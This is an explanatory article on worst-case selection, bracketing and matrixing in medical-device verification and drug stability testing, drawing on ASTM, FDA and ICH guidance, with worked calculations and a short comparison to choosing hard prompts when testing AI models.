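# Worst-case selection, bracketing and matrixing in verification testing, and what they imply for tests on hard AI prompts

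## What does it mean to shrink a test matrix?

In verification testing, a manufacturer checks a design against its written requirements. The maker of a balloon catheter (a thin tube with an inflatable tip, which doctors use to widen a narrowed artery) has to show that the balloon withstands its rated pressure. A drug company has to show that a tablet stays within its specification until the expiry date. Most of these products come in many versions, and testing every version against every requirement takes more time and money than companies want to spend. So they test some versions and argue that the results hold for the others. The common ways of doing this are worst-case selection, bracketing and matrixing, and each depends on an assumption about untested versions or combinations. Testers of AI models face a related problem. They can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts users will send,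 and they often pick ones they expect to cause trouble.

### Verification, configurations and the matrix

*Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997), from the US drug and device regulator, the FDA, defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. Validation is the wider check that the product meets its users' needs. The FDA illustrates the difference with a building. Verification checks whether the roof can bear a given wind load per square metre, while validation checks whether it will withstand the weather at the building site. A fire alarm within 50 metres of every point in the building satisfies a written requirement, but the occupants may still not hear it.

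Production testing checks a factory's output for assembly mistakes, and the FDA warns that some manufacturers confuse it with verification. For example, a production-line leak test on a sealed enclosure will catch a badly closed seal, but it may miss gas that diffuses slowly through the packaging material. That diffusion comes from the choice of material, so every unit has it, however carefully it was assembled.

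A configuration is one version of a product, defined by its size, strength, container, or some combination of these. The variables that distinguish configurations, such as diameter or strength, are called design factors. *Standard Guide for Design Verification Device Size and Sample Size Selection* (2015), from the standards body ASTM International, includes an example of a family of balloon catheters with diameters from 3 to 7 mm and lengths from 10 to 50 mm. Customers can order any diameter with any length, which makes 25 configurations. How much these differ depends on the requirement being tested. All 25 have the same connector at the end the doctor holds, so any one of them will do for a test of the connector. But for a test of how the balloon's diameter changes with pressure, each diameter is a different design.

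For drugs, the table also includes time. Companies store samples for years and test them at intervals to establish the shelf life, the period for which they can show that the product stays within its specification. Suppose a tablet comes in three strengths and three container sizes. The company stores three batches of each combination and tests them at 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. That is 3 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 216 tests, and the test matrix is the table of all 216. A fourth strength would add 72. This count covers only one storage condition, and companies usually have to study more than one.

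A full design tests every combination in the matrix, and a reduced design leaves some out. These terms come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry agree on common technical guidelines. The European Medicines Agency published ICH's guideline on the subject, known as Q1D, as *Bracketing and Matrixing designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002). ICH has since adopted a single guideline on stability testing, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*. The new text supersedes Q1D and its companion documents, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products*. The 2002 text is still a convenient source of definitions and small worked examples.

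### Which configurations, and how many units

Planners of a verification test must decide which configurations to test and how many units of each. People often confuse these two decisions. ASTM's catheter guide covers them in separate sections, using "device size" for the catalogue model and "sample size" for the number of specimens tested.

The confusion arises easily because people usually ask how many units to test. *Determining Reliability Requirements and Testing Costs in the Early Stages* (Eubanks, 2010) gives the example of a systems engineer working on a single-use auto-injector for patients at home. The injector needs to be 95% reliable, and the engineer wants to know how many to test. A project manager then asks what the testing will cost. Both assume that the injector comes in only one version. If it came in four doses and two needle lengths, the engineer would also have to decide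 which of the eight versions to test, and no formula for the number of units would help with that decision.

The company can use fewer balloon catheters by testing fewer units of each size or by testing fewer sizes. A common sample for a pass/fail test is 59 units, so testing all 25 sizes takes 1,475 catheters. Cutting the sample to 22 units of each size lowers the total to 550, but the company learns less about every size. If it instead tests 59 units of a single size, it needs only those 59 and learns as much about that size as it would have from the full test, but it has to support its claims about the other 24 with an argument. Worst-case selection, bracketing and matrixing all save units in this second way.

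### The zero-failure rule

The claim the company wants to make determines how many units it must test. An example of a confidence and reliability claim is "with 95% confidence, at least 95% of units pass". Reliability means the probability that a unit does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers shorten the claim to 95/95, or R95C95 in ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021). Cheng, Kupfer and colleagues (2019) say that sampling plans for verification are less well known than the plans factories use to accept or reject manufactured lots, although device makers need both.

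The simplest plan is to test n units and require that all of them pass. Suppose that each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others. A single unit then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

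This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the probability of seeing at least one failure in the test would be more than 95%. For n = 59 the bound is 4.95%, so 59 passes support a 95/95 claim. For n = 58 it is 5.03%, which is slightly too high to support that claim.

Solving for n gives the form engineers usually quote, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence and R the reliability. They call it the success-run theorem, and Jose (2023) describes it as one of the most common statistical rationales for sample sizes with pass/fail data. Claiming 90% reliability with 90% confidence takes 22 units, and claiming 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299. Beyond a few dozen units, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, so a tester who wants to claim a failure rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many units. The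 formula has no solution when R is 100%, so no finite number of passes can show that none of the devices will fail.

The confidence figure describes how the procedure performs over many uses, not the probability that this particular product meets the requirement. For a given set of test results, claiming higher reliability lowers the confidence. ASTM calculates that the same 22 passes that support 90% reliability with 90% confidence support 95% reliability with only about 68% confidence.

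Zero-failure plans use few units, but good products often fail them. A device with a true reliability of 99%, well above a 95% requirement, gets through 59 tests without a failure only about 55% of the time. In a similar example from ASTM, the requirement is a mean life of 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, and a product needs a true mean life of about 4,330 hours to have an even chance of passing. Companies that expect an occasional failure can use a plan that allows for it. A 95/95 plan requires 93 units if it allows one failure and 124 if it allows two. Companies can often test fewer units if they measure a quantity, such as the pressure at which each balloon bursts, and have good reason to assume a particular statistical distribution for it.

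### What random sampling adds

The p in the derivation is a failure rate, and random sampling determines which population it describes. If the tester draws 59 units at random from a large population, the probability p that each draw fails is the share of defective units in that population, so the bound applies to that share. It does not cover units that had no chance of being selected.

If the tester takes 59 balloons of one medium size at random from one production lot, the 4.95% bound applies to that lot. The company needs evidence that its manufacturing process is stable to extend the bound to next year's lots. ASTM leaves sampling across lots out of the catheter guide because companies typically handle it separately, in process validation. The company also needs an engineering argument about how size affects failure to extend the bound to the largest balloon in the catalogue. Testing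 more medium balloons would tighten the bound only for that size.

The tester could instead draw units from all 25 sizes, but then the result depends on the mixture. Suppose one size always fails and the other 24 never do. If the tester gives each size an equal chance, the failure rate in the mixture is 4%, and there is about a 9% chance that 59 draws include no failures. If that happens, the resulting upper bound of 4.95% is correct for the mixture that the tester used. But if the bad size makes up 20% of what hospitals buy, 20% of devices fail in actual use, which is about four times the bound, and the failure rate for patients who get that size is 100%.

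The missing information is the operational profile, which is how often each configuration, or each kind of input, occurs in use. If configuration i accounts for a share w_i of use and fails at rate p_i, the failure rate in use is the sum of w_i × p_i over all configurations. A random sample whose mixture matches the operational profile estimates this sum directly. A sample with a different mixture estimates a different number, unless the tester knows both mixtures and corrects for the difference. Even a perfect estimate of the sum is only an average, so a rare configuration can fail often without changing it much.

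### Ways to test less than everything

One alternative to a full design is to test a random sample of the configurations. This requires no engineering knowledge and supports a statistical claim about the whole matrix, but it is a poor way to find a single bad configuration. If one of the 25 balloon sizes is defective, a random sample of five sizes misses it 80% of the time, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of including it has to test 24.

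Engineers usually know something about which sizes are likely to fail, so they can choose to test only the worst-case configuration, the one they judge most likely to fail a given requirement. This relies on the worst-case assumption, that the tested configuration fails at least as often as every configuration it stands for. If the assumption is true, 59 passes on a random sample of the worst size put a ceiling of 4.95% on the failure rate of every size. The operational profile doesn't affect this ceiling, because no mixture of sizes can fail more often than the worst size. If the assumption is false, the ceiling holds only for the size tested.

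Bracketing means testing only the extremes of a design factor and using those results to represent everything in between. For the tablet, the company would test the lowest and highest strengths in the smallest and largest containers, which takes 2 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 96 tests instead of 216. The company has to assume that the stability of the extremes represents that of the middle strength and container.

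In matrixing, the company tests a planned subset of the combinations at each time point and a different subset at the next. One example in the European Medicines Agency text keeps all 27 combinations of batch, strength and container in the study but skips one or two of the eight time points for each, which leaves 171 tests. The company assumes that the samples tested at a given time represent all the samples at that time.

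In the last three of these methods, a person uses knowledge of the product to decide what to leave out, so the claim about the whole matrix is only as good as that knowledge. Testers of AI models rely on similar judgement when they assemble a hard-prompt set, a collection of test prompts chosen because the testers expect the model to fail on them. They hope that a model that copes with these will also cope with ordinary requests. If a model passes on 59 such prompts, putting n = 59 into the formula gives 4.95%. That figure has to be a bound on the failure rate in some population, but it is unclear which population the hand-picked prompts represent. The testers did not draw them at random from what users send, and they have no equivalent of the table of 25 balloons that lists every possible prompt and shows where the hard ones sit.

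## How do device makers pick the worst-case configuration?

A balloon catheter has to meet many requirements, and the size most likely to fail one of them may easily pass another. In its catheter guide, ASTM therefore recommends that companies choose which sizes to test for each requirement separately. They should do this before testing starts and justify leaving out any sizes. ASTM still lists the guide's 2021 reapproval as the active edition.

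### Grouping sizes by shared features

An engineer using the method starts with one requirement and lists the design features that affect it, which ASTM calls essential design outputs. The connector at the doctor's end is a standard twist fitting called a luer lock. Whether it holds depends on its thread dimensions and the material of the part around it. The shaft's strength when pulled depends on its material, cross-section and bond design. Balloon compliance, meaning how the diameter grows with pressure, depends on the balloon's diameter, material and wall thickness. Deflation time depends on the balloon's volume and the design of the channel that drains it.

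The engineer then groups the 25 sizes so that those features are the same within each group. All 25 form one group for the connector, five for compliance (one for each diameter) and two for shaft strength (one for each shaft design). For deflation time, ASTM counts 25 different balloon volumes across the two shaft designs.

The most direct option is to test one size from every group. For the connector, the company can use its best seller or a size it already needs for another test. For shaft strength, it tests one size with each shaft. ASTM also lets a company mix several sizes from the same group in one sample and pool the results. With a sample of 59 units per group, the connector test needs 59 catheters and the shaft test needs 118.

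A company that tests every group does not have to claim that any size is the worst, but it still relies on its list of features. If it buys connectors in two plastics and leaves the plastic off the list, a test of one kind of connector provides no direct evidence about the other.

### Testing only the worst group

Testing all the groups for deflation time would be expensive. ASTM accepts a test of the worst group alone when engineers understand well how the features affect the result. On a given shaft, a larger balloon takes longer to empty, so the largest balloon can represent all the smaller ones. The company therefore needs to test only two sizes, the largest on each shaft.

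An invented example shows why testing only the largest balloon in the catalogue may not be enough. Suppose the balloons of 3 to 5 mm use a thin shaft and those of 6 and 7 mm use a thick one. The largest balloon on each shaft is 50 mm long. The 5 mm balloon holds about 0.98 ml and the 7 mm balloon about 1.92 ml. Flow through a narrow round channel increases with the fourth power of the channel's width, so if the thin shaft's channel is 20% narrower, it carries only about 41% as much liquid under the same pressure. The 5 mm balloon would then take about 25% longer to empty than the 7 mm balloon, although it holds about half as much.

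The worst-case size also depends on the limit each size has to meet. If the company allows a 7 mm balloon 20 seconds to deflate but a 3 mm balloon only 8 seconds, the slowest balloon may not be the one closest to its limit. ASTM says the company can either test a worst-case size for each limit or calculate a safety factor for every size (the ratio of what the device can do to what it must do) and test the size with the lowest.

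A requirement with both an upper and a lower limit can have a different worst case for each. For example, a protective sleeve over the balloon has to be tight enough to stay on in the box and loose enough for the doctor to pull off. The worst case for removal is the size with the tightest sleeve, and the worst case for staying on is the size with the loosest.

When nobody knows which size is worst, ASTM suggests testing a subset of the groups, such as the smallest and largest diameters at the shortest and longest lengths. For the catheter family, that means testing four sizes (3 × 10, 3 × 50, 7 × 10 and 7 × 50 mm). This is a form of bracketing, and it leaves 21 sizes untested.

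ASTM accepts several kinds of evidence for the choice of a worst case. A company can use past data from a similar device or from its own development work, engineering judgement, analysis, computer simulation or a safety factor calculation. ASTM does not rank these, but it warns that the actual worst size may differ from the theoretical one. A calculation is at least easy for another engineer to check, and ASTM's guide includes a simple one for burst pressure.

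### Calculating which balloon is closest to bursting

A balloon under pressure stretches around its circumference, and engineers call the resulting stress in the wall hoop stress. To derive it, imagine cutting a cylindrical balloon of length L in half lengthwise. The pressure P pushes the two halves apart with a force of P × D × L, where D is the diameter. Two strips of wall hold the halves together, each with an area of T × L, where T is the wall thickness. Dividing the force by the total area of the strips gives the formula in the guide:

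hoop stress = P·D / (2T)

The length cancels out, so a long balloon and a short one of the same diameter have the same hoop stress. The formula assumes the wall is thin compared with the diameter.

For P, ASTM uses the rated burst pressure, the highest pressure the label allows. This matters because companies may rate different sizes differently. The table uses invented ratings and a wall thickness of 0.020 mm for every balloon. The last column shows the stress if all five were rated at 12 atmospheres.

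| Balloon diameter | Rated pressure | Hoop stress at rated pressure | Hoop stress at 12 atm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 24 atm | 182 MPa | 91 MPa |
| 4 mm | 17 atm | 172 MPa | 122 MPa |
| 5 mm | 13 atm | 165 MPa | 152 MPa |
| 6 mm | 10 atm | 152 MPa | 182 MPa |
| 7 mm | 8 atm | 142 MPa | 213 MPa |

For the 3 mm balloon, the calculation is 24 × 3 / (2 × 0.020) = 1,800 atmospheres, or about 182 megapascals (MPa). The 7 mm balloon reaches only 142 MPa at its own rated pressure. So the smallest balloon is the worst case in this family, and the largest has the most margin. The largest would be the worst case if all the balloons had the same rated pressure.

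The ranking is also sensitive to small differences in wall thickness. If the 7 mm balloon had a wall of 0.015 mm instead of 0.020 mm, its stress at 8 atmospheres would rise to about 189 MPa and it would become the worst case. The engineer therefore needs measured thicknesses for every size.

ASTM allows this use of the formula only if the finished device always fails in the balloon. If some catheters leak at a seal first, the size with the highest hoop stress may not be the first to fail. The company needs test data on finished catheters to know whether the condition holds.

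### Simulating fatigue in a stent

A stent is a small mesh tube that doctors expand inside an artery to hold it open. It stays in the body permanently and flexes with every heartbeat, so one of the main risks is fatigue, in which repeated loading eventually cracks the metal. Because the geometry is too complicated for a simple formula, engineers use finite element analysis, a computer simulation that divides the stent into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each.

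Under ASTM's procedure, the engineer runs this analysis for each diameter, or for each version of any other property that matters, and finds where the stress or strain is most severe. The engineer then compares that value with the limit the material can endure over its required life. This gives a fatigue safety factor for each size, and the company can test the size with the lowest factor as the worst case.

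The FDA's *Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling for Intravascular Stents* (2010) suggests a Goodman analysis or another method of calculating fatigue life. Goodman's method uses two stresses, because fatigue depends on how much the stress varies as well as on how high it is. The mean stress is the average over a heartbeat, and the alternating stress is the amount by which it rises and falls around that average. The usual form of the equation is:

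1 / safety factor = (alternating stress / endurance limit) + (mean stress / tensile strength)

The endurance limit is the alternating stress that the metal can survive indefinitely when the mean stress is zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the metal has an endurance limit of 300 MPa and a tensile strength of 900 MPa. The simulation of a small stent gives a mean stress of 360 MPa and an alternating stress of 60 MPa, so its safety factor is 1 / (0.20 + 0.40), or about 1.67. A large stent has a mean stress of 240 MPa and an alternating stress of 120 MPa, so its safety factor is 1 / (0.40 + 0.27), or about 1.5. The large stent is the worst case because its safety factor is lower, even though its peak stress is 360 MPa and the small stent's is 420 MPa. An engineer who compared only peak stresses could therefore choose the wrong size.

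The simulation's result depends on what the engineer puts into it. The FDA recommends including the stress left over from manufacture, from crimping the stent onto its balloon and from expanding it in the artery. It also asks how much the result changes when dimensions vary within their tolerances. It recommends checking the simulation against a physical experiment, for example by squeezing a real stent and comparing the force with the predicted one. A company that simulates only some of its sizes should explain why those sizes are the worst cases.

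The chosen size then goes through an accelerated durability test equivalent to ten years in the body, or about 380 million heartbeats at 72 a minute. The FDA expects this test to reveal problems the simulation left out, such as manufacturing anomalies. But the claim that the untested sizes would last at least as long still rests on the simulation.

### What the FDA asks of stent makers

For most tests, the FDA's default is the same four-corner scheme that ASTM suggests when the worst size is unknown. The FDA's example is a coronary stent made in four diameters from 2.5 to 4.0 mm and four lengths from 8 to 24 mm. The company tests four of the 16 sizes and repeats this for each different stent design. For some tests the FDA recommends other sizes, and the table shows them for the same stent.

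| Test | Sizes the FDA recommends | How many of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Default, including repeated inflation of the balloon | Four corners | 4 |
| Burst pressure and balloon compliance | Every diameter at the longest length, plus the smallest and largest diameters at the shortest | 6 |
| Particles shed during use, and coating integrity | Four corners plus an intermediate size | 5 |
| Inflation and deflation time | Largest diameter at the longest length, plus any others the company judges necessary | At least 1 |
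| Visibility on X-ray | Smallest diameter at the shortest length | 1 |
| Stiffness and strength against squeezing | Every diameter, and several lengths if length matters | At least 4 |

The worst sizes for deflation time and X-ray visibility are at opposite ends of the range, because the largest balloon holds the most fluid and the smallest stent is presumably the hardest to see.

For the burst test, the FDA recommends testing every diameter, plus the shortest length at the smallest and largest diameters. This is more sizes than the hoop-stress formula would require. The formula has no term for length, so one size per diameter would be enough, and a single worst diameter might be enough if the calculation were reliable. The FDA also counts leaks in the shaft or seals as failures, which the formula doesn't cover.

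The FDA defines rated burst pressure as the pressure that 99.9% of balloons survive, with 95% confidence. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this would take 2,995 balloons of each size without a burst, or nearly 18,000 for the six sizes. The FDA instead recommends inflating each balloon in steps until it fails, then calculating the rating by analyzing the pressures statistically. The repeated-inflation test has a lower target. It must show with 95% confidence that 90% of balloons survive ten inflations, which would take 29 balloons without a failure.

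A company can choose other sizes if it provides a scientific rationale. For stress, fatigue, durability and stent securement (the force needed to dislodge a stent from its balloon), the FDA gives no fixed list of sizes and asks the company to identify the worst case. For securement, it also asks the company to explain why the results apply to the untested sizes.

Past data can sometimes replace new tests. If a new generation of a stent keeps some feature of the old one, the company may cite earlier tests on the same device family and explain why they are relevant. The FDA says a general appeal to experience, such as noting that other stents have used the same alloy, is usually not adequate.

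The FDA's *Select Updates for Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling for Intravascular Stents* (2015) adds advice on corrosion. For pitting, in which small holes form in the metal, the company should choose the most susceptible size based on surface area, overall size or geometry. It should consider whether tight curves are harder to polish, because a poor finish makes corrosion more likely. For the release of nickel, which can be toxic, the FDA gives the largest surface area as an example of a worst case. So the worst cases for pitting and nickel release may be different stents in the same family. If the worst-case stent for pitting does not fit in the test apparatus, the company can use another size or a shortened sample and explain why.

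Test conditions can have a worst case too. The FDA recommends testing most coronary stents in a model artery with a bend of 15 mm radius, which it describes as the worst case for 90% of the population. Some of the remaining 10% may have sharper bends. The FDA also cautions that the worst combination of device and conditions occasionally lies in the middle of the range. In magnetic resonance imaging, a stronger magnet does not necessarily heat a stent more, because heating depends on how the stent's length compares with the wavelength of the scanner's radio waves. The FDA therefore recommends testing at every field strength that the label will mention.

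### One device standing for a family

Manufacturers of instruments that hospitals clean, sterilise and reuse have to show that their cleaning instructions work. The FDA's *Reprocessing Medical Devices in Health Care Settings* (2015) covers this requirement. According to the regulatory website RegDesk, the FDA allows manufacturers to group devices with similar designs or materials into a product family. A manufacturer may then be able to test only the device that is hardest to reprocess, called the master device, and apply the results to devices that are no harder to reprocess. It has to show that the differences within the family are not significant.

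Choosing the master device usually takes more judgement than choosing a balloon. In *Designing the Worst-Case Test to Get Best Case Results*, which gives the view from the testing company WuXi AppTec, Fowler considers complexity the most important factor. He also looks at size, the challenges of each feature and whether the material is hard to clean. No equation combines these into a single score, so a long instrument with a narrow channel and a short one with a complicated hinge could each be a reasonable choice. Fowler allows for more than one master device.

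The dirt used in a cleaning test can also have a worst case. If an instrument is exposed to both blood and mucus in use, Fowler recommends testing with a mixture of the two, because it may be harder to remove than either alone. Similarly, the FDA says a manufacturer that recommends a protective cover should still write its cleaning instructions as if the device had been used without one, because a cover can leak without anybody noticing.

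Manufacturers of new single-use devices face a related choice when they sterilise them with ethylene oxide, a gas that kills microorganisms. The published edition of the international standard for this process, ISO 11135, dates from 2014. A final draft of the third edition reached the approval stage in May 2026, according to ISO's *Sterilization of health-care products*. An earlier draft, CEN's *Sterilization of health-care products* (2025), contains a clause on product equivalence and an annex on how to evaluate it.

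According to the draft, the number of surviving microorganisms falls roughly exponentially as treatment continues, so there is always some chance that one survives. That chance depends on how many microorganisms were on the device, how resistant they are and what surrounds them during treatment. To find the product in a family that is hardest to sterilize, a company therefore has to consider how contaminated each product is and how easily the gas reaches every part of it.

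These two factors can point to different products. Suppose a simple clip starts with 1,000 microorganisms and the gas reduces the number tenfold every 10 minutes. A long, narrow tube starts with only 100, but the gas reaches them slowly, so each tenfold reduction takes 15 minutes. After 90 minutes, the expected number of survivors is one in a million on the clip and one in ten thousand in the tube. The tube is the worst case by a factor of 100, although it started with fewer microorganisms. In a treatment shorter than 30 minutes, the clip would have been worse.

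Companies often use a process challenge device, an item with a known resistance to the sterilisation process. It might contain resistant bacterial spores where the gas has trouble reaching. The draft includes guidance on choosing such a device and showing that it is appropriate. Engineers can check the choice by running a deliberately shortened cycle. If spores survive in the challenge device but nothing survives on the products, that is direct evidence that the device is harder to sterilise. Manufacturers can rarely check a worst-case choice this easily for a property like fatigue, where one test can represent ten years of use.

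When cleaning instructions give a range of times, temperatures or dilutions, Fowler recommends testing the least rigorous value, since a stronger treatment should clean at least as well. The FDA is stricter about sterilisation instructions for hospitals and recommends that manufacturers avoid ranges such as 121–132 °C. A range implies that the manufacturer has validated every value in between, and that hospitals can buy wraps, indicators and other accessories that the FDA has cleared for all the intermediate cycles.

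## How does bracketing work in drug stability testing?

Drug companies also make claims about a whole range when they use bracketing to set a shelf life for a medicine's untested strengths and container sizes. The 2002 ICH guideline Q1D sets out when this is acceptable.

### Why stability studies get so large

A full design for the tablet with three strengths and three container sizes needed 216 tests under one storage condition. Companies usually also run an accelerated study, in which they keep samples in a hotter, more humid chamber to speed up any degradation. Testing each of the 27 combinations of batch, strength and container at three time points adds 81 tests, for a total of 297. Each test measures several properties, such as how much of the drug is left, how much has broken down, how much water the tablet has absorbed and how fast it dissolves. With four properties, the 297 tests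 produce 1,188 results.

A company also can't easily correct a bad choice of samples. If it decides in month 30 that it should have stored some 75 mg tablets, it has to start again at month 0, whereas an engineer who doubts that the 7 mm balloon was the right one to burst can burst a 3 mm balloon the next day.

### Testing the four corners

The European Medicines Agency's published version of Q1D includes an example with strengths of 50, 75 and 100 mg and plastic bottles of 15, 100 and 500 ml. The company tests only the 50 and 100 mg strengths, each in the 15 and 500 ml bottles, using three batches of each combination.

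| Bottle | 50 mg | 75 mg | 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ml | 3 batches | Not tested | 3 batches |
| 100 ml | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 500 ml | 3 batches | Not tested | 3 batches |

This covers 12 of the 27 combinations of batch and configuration. The company tests all 12 at every time point, as it would in a full design. The study includes no 75 mg tablets and no 100 ml bottles, so the company sells five of its nine configurations based on results from the other four.

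Bracketing saves more testing as the number of versions grows. Five strengths and five bottle sizes, with three batches of each strength, make 75 combinations, but bracketing would still test only the 12 at the four corners. Q1D sets no limit on how many versions can sit between the extremes.

Bracketing requires less knowledge than picking a single worst case. The company tests both the 50 mg and the 100 mg tablet, so it doesn't have to know which degrades faster. But it does have to know that the 75 mg tablet doesn't degrade faster than both. ICH does not consider a bracketing design appropriate if the company cannot demonstrate that the strengths and containers it selected are the extremes.

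### When strengths form a range

The stability of a 75 mg tablet may not fall between that of the 50 mg and 100 mg tablets. Whether it does depends mainly on what else is in the tablet, and ICH asks for more justification the more the formulations differ.

The easiest case is a set of strengths with identical or closely related formulations. ICH gives three examples: capsules filled with different amounts of the same powder blend, tablets pressed from different amounts of the same granulation (the drug and the inactive ingredients, formed into granules), and oral solutions that differ only in minor ingredients such as colouring or flavouring. The tablets have the same composition and differ mainly in size. A larger tablet has less surface for its weight, so air and moisture reach less of it. If the three tablets have the same shape, the 75 mg tablet has about 13% less surface per milligram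 than the 50 mg tablet, and the 100 mg tablet has about 21% less than the 50 mg tablet, so the middle strength is also in the middle for exposure to air and moisture.

Sometimes the proportions change as well. Suppose all three tablets weigh 200 mg, so the drug makes up 25%, 37.5% or 50% of the weight and inactive ingredients the rest. The drug may degrade at a different rate in each strength because the amount of inactive ingredients differs. ICH allows bracketing here if the company provides further justification, for example by showing that batches of the different strengths from clinical trials or development had comparable stability.

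Companies generally should not use bracketing if the strengths contain different inactive ingredients. Lactose, a common filler, can react with some drugs. If a company used lactose only in the 75 mg tablet, tests of the 50 and 100 mg tablets would not detect that reaction, and the 75 mg tablet could be less stable than either.

ICH allows reduced designs for most drug products, but a company needs additional justification for a complex delivery system in which the drug and the device could interact in many ways. An inhaler is a likely example. Bracketing generally does not apply to the drug substance, which is the active ingredient before the company turns it into a tablet or a solution. This makes sense because a bulk powder has no strengths to bracket.

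### When bottles form a range

A company can bracket containers only if they all belong to the same container closure system, meaning the same kind of bottle and cap. It can then bracket either container size or fill if the other stays constant. If both vary, ICH warns companies not to assume that the smallest and largest containers are the extremes.

Moisture shows why. Water vapour passes slowly through the wall of a plastic bottle, and the tablets inside share whatever gets in. If k is the amount of water that passes through each square centimetre per day, A is the bottle's surface area, t is the time in days and n is the number of tablets, each tablet absorbs roughly

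water per tablet = k·A·t / n

The table applies this formula to the three bottle sizes in ICH's example. All the other numbers are invented. Each bottle is a cylinder as tall as it is wide, the walls are equally thick, and k is 0.002 mg. The formula ignores leakage around the cap and assumes water enters at a constant rate.

| Bottle | Tablets | Surface area | Surface per ml of bottle | Surface per tablet | Water per tablet after 36 months |
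|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ml | 30 | 34 cm² | 2.2 cm² | 1.1 cm² | 2.5 mg |
| 100 ml | 60 | 119 cm² | 1.2 cm² | 2.0 cm² | 4.4 mg |
| 500 ml | 500 | 349 cm² | 0.7 cm² | 0.7 cm² | 1.5 mg |

Each tablet in the 100 ml bottle absorbs more water than one in the 15 or 500 ml bottle, because the 100 ml bottle is only loosely filled. An engineer who looked only at surface area per millilitre, which falls steadily as the bottles get bigger, would miss this and conclude that the 15 and 500 ml bottles are the extremes.

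Suppose a tablet fails its specification once it has absorbed 3 mg of water. This takes about 44 months in the 15 ml bottle and about 71 months in the 500 ml bottle, so every sample in a 36-month bracketed study of those two sizes passes this test. The company then prints a 36-month shelf life on all three bottles, even though tablets in the 100 ml bottle fail after about 25 months.

The worst case can fall in the middle of the range when bottle size and fill change together, because they have opposite effects on the surface per tablet. If only one of them changed, the worst case would be at one end. With 30 tablets in every bottle, the surface per tablet would rise steadily with bottle size. With 100 ml bottles holding 30, 60 or 100 tablets, it would fall steadily as the fill increased.

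ICH's remedy is to compare the characteristics that affect stability and choose the extremes from those. Its list includes wall thickness, closure shape, surface area relative to volume, headspace (the air above the contents) relative to volume, and the rate at which water vapour or oxygen gets in per dose. In the invented example, the company should bracket with the 100 ml and 500 ml bottles and treat the 15 ml bottle as the intermediate.

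The company still has to measure its actual bottles. If the wall of the 15 ml bottle were half as thick as the others, water would pass through it about twice as fast. Its tablets would then absorb about 4.9 mg, and the smallest bottle would be the worst case after all.

The extremes can also depend on how the drug degrades. Suppose each tablet takes up 0.25 ml and the drug reacts with oxygen in the headspace. The 15 ml bottle holds about 0.25 ml of air per tablet, the 100 ml bottle about 1.4 ml and the 500 ml bottle about 0.75 ml. The extremes for trapped oxygen are therefore the 100 ml and 15 ml bottles, while for moisture they are the 100 ml and 500 ml bottles. A company that wanted to bracket both would have to test all three sizes, so bracketing would not reduce the number of container sizes it tests.

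A company can also bracket across different closures on the same container if it can justify doing so, for instance by comparing how fast moisture or oxygen gets through each.

### When the extremes disagree

The four corners often have different shelf lives. ICH says a company should then treat the intermediates as no more stable than the least stable extreme. Suppose the 50 mg tablets last 24 months in the 15 ml bottle and the other three corners last 36. The five untested configurations then get a shelf life of at most 24 months. Read literally, the rule applies this limit even to the 75 mg tablet in the 500 ml bottle, although both neighbouring corners last 36 months.

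The rule can cost a company money. If the 75 mg tablets really last 30 months, the company gives up six months of shelf life because it has no data to support them. ICH tells companies to assess how a bracketing design would affect the shelf life before adopting it, and warns that any reduced design may lead to a shorter shelf life than a full design would.

The rule is cautious only if the company has identified the extremes correctly. In the moisture example, a company that wrongly bracketed with the 15 and 500 ml bottles could follow the rule and still give the 100 ml bottle 36 months, because both tested bottles lasted that long. If it had bracketed with the 100 and 500 ml bottles, it would have seen the 100 ml bottle fail before 36 months. The 15 ml bottle would then have received the same short shelf life, although its tablets would have lasted 44 months. This would waste some good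 tablets, but the wrong bracket would leave patients with tablets that no longer met their specification.

Q1D gives conditions and examples but no data on how often an intermediate version has proved less stable than both extremes. It describes what regulators and industry agree is a reasonable argument, and a company has to supply the evidence for its own product.

If results for the corners start to diverge partway through, the company can switch to full testing or a less reduced design, as long as it justifies the change and adjusts the statistical analysis. It must then continue the extra testing through all the remaining time points. In practice, this works only if the company stored samples of the intermediate versions at the start, because it cannot use a tablet made in month 12 to find out how the original batches have held up at 18 months.

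A company may also decide during the study not to sell one of the extremes, such as the 100 mg tablet. It can keep testing the 100 mg samples, because they still support the shelf life of the 75 mg tablet. But the 75 mg tablet is now the highest strength on the market, and nobody has tested it. ICH therefore asks the company to commit to stability studies on the marketed extremes after approval.

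### From Q1D to the new Q1

ICH released its first stability guideline, Q1A, in 1993. It was one of the organisation's earliest documents, according to *Convergence*, a report from the 2025 conference of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). A later version of Q1A allowed companies to use bracketing and matrixing if they could justify it, but gave no further guidance. Q1D accompanies that version and supplies the guidance. European regulators approved Q1D in February 2002, and it took effect that August. The FDA published its version in January 2003, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

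By then ICH was building up a series of separate stability guidelines, Q1A to Q1F, along with Q5C for biotechnological products. In November 2020, most members of an ICH discussion group on drug quality named stability and specifications their highest priorities for revision, according to RAPS's *ICH releases overhauled stability guideline*. ICH members endorsed the resulting single draft, Q1, for consultation on 11 April 2025. It was five times as long as the version of Q1A it revised.

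*Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), the FDA's copy of the draft, shows how ICH reorganised the material. The main text has a section on analysing studies that test every combination of several factors, while Annex 1, "Reduced Stability Protocol Design", covers reduced designs. ICH wrote Q1D for new drug substances and products, but the draft covers a very wide range of products, including vaccines, gene therapies and generic drugs. Companies cannot necessarily use bracketing for every product that Q1 covers.

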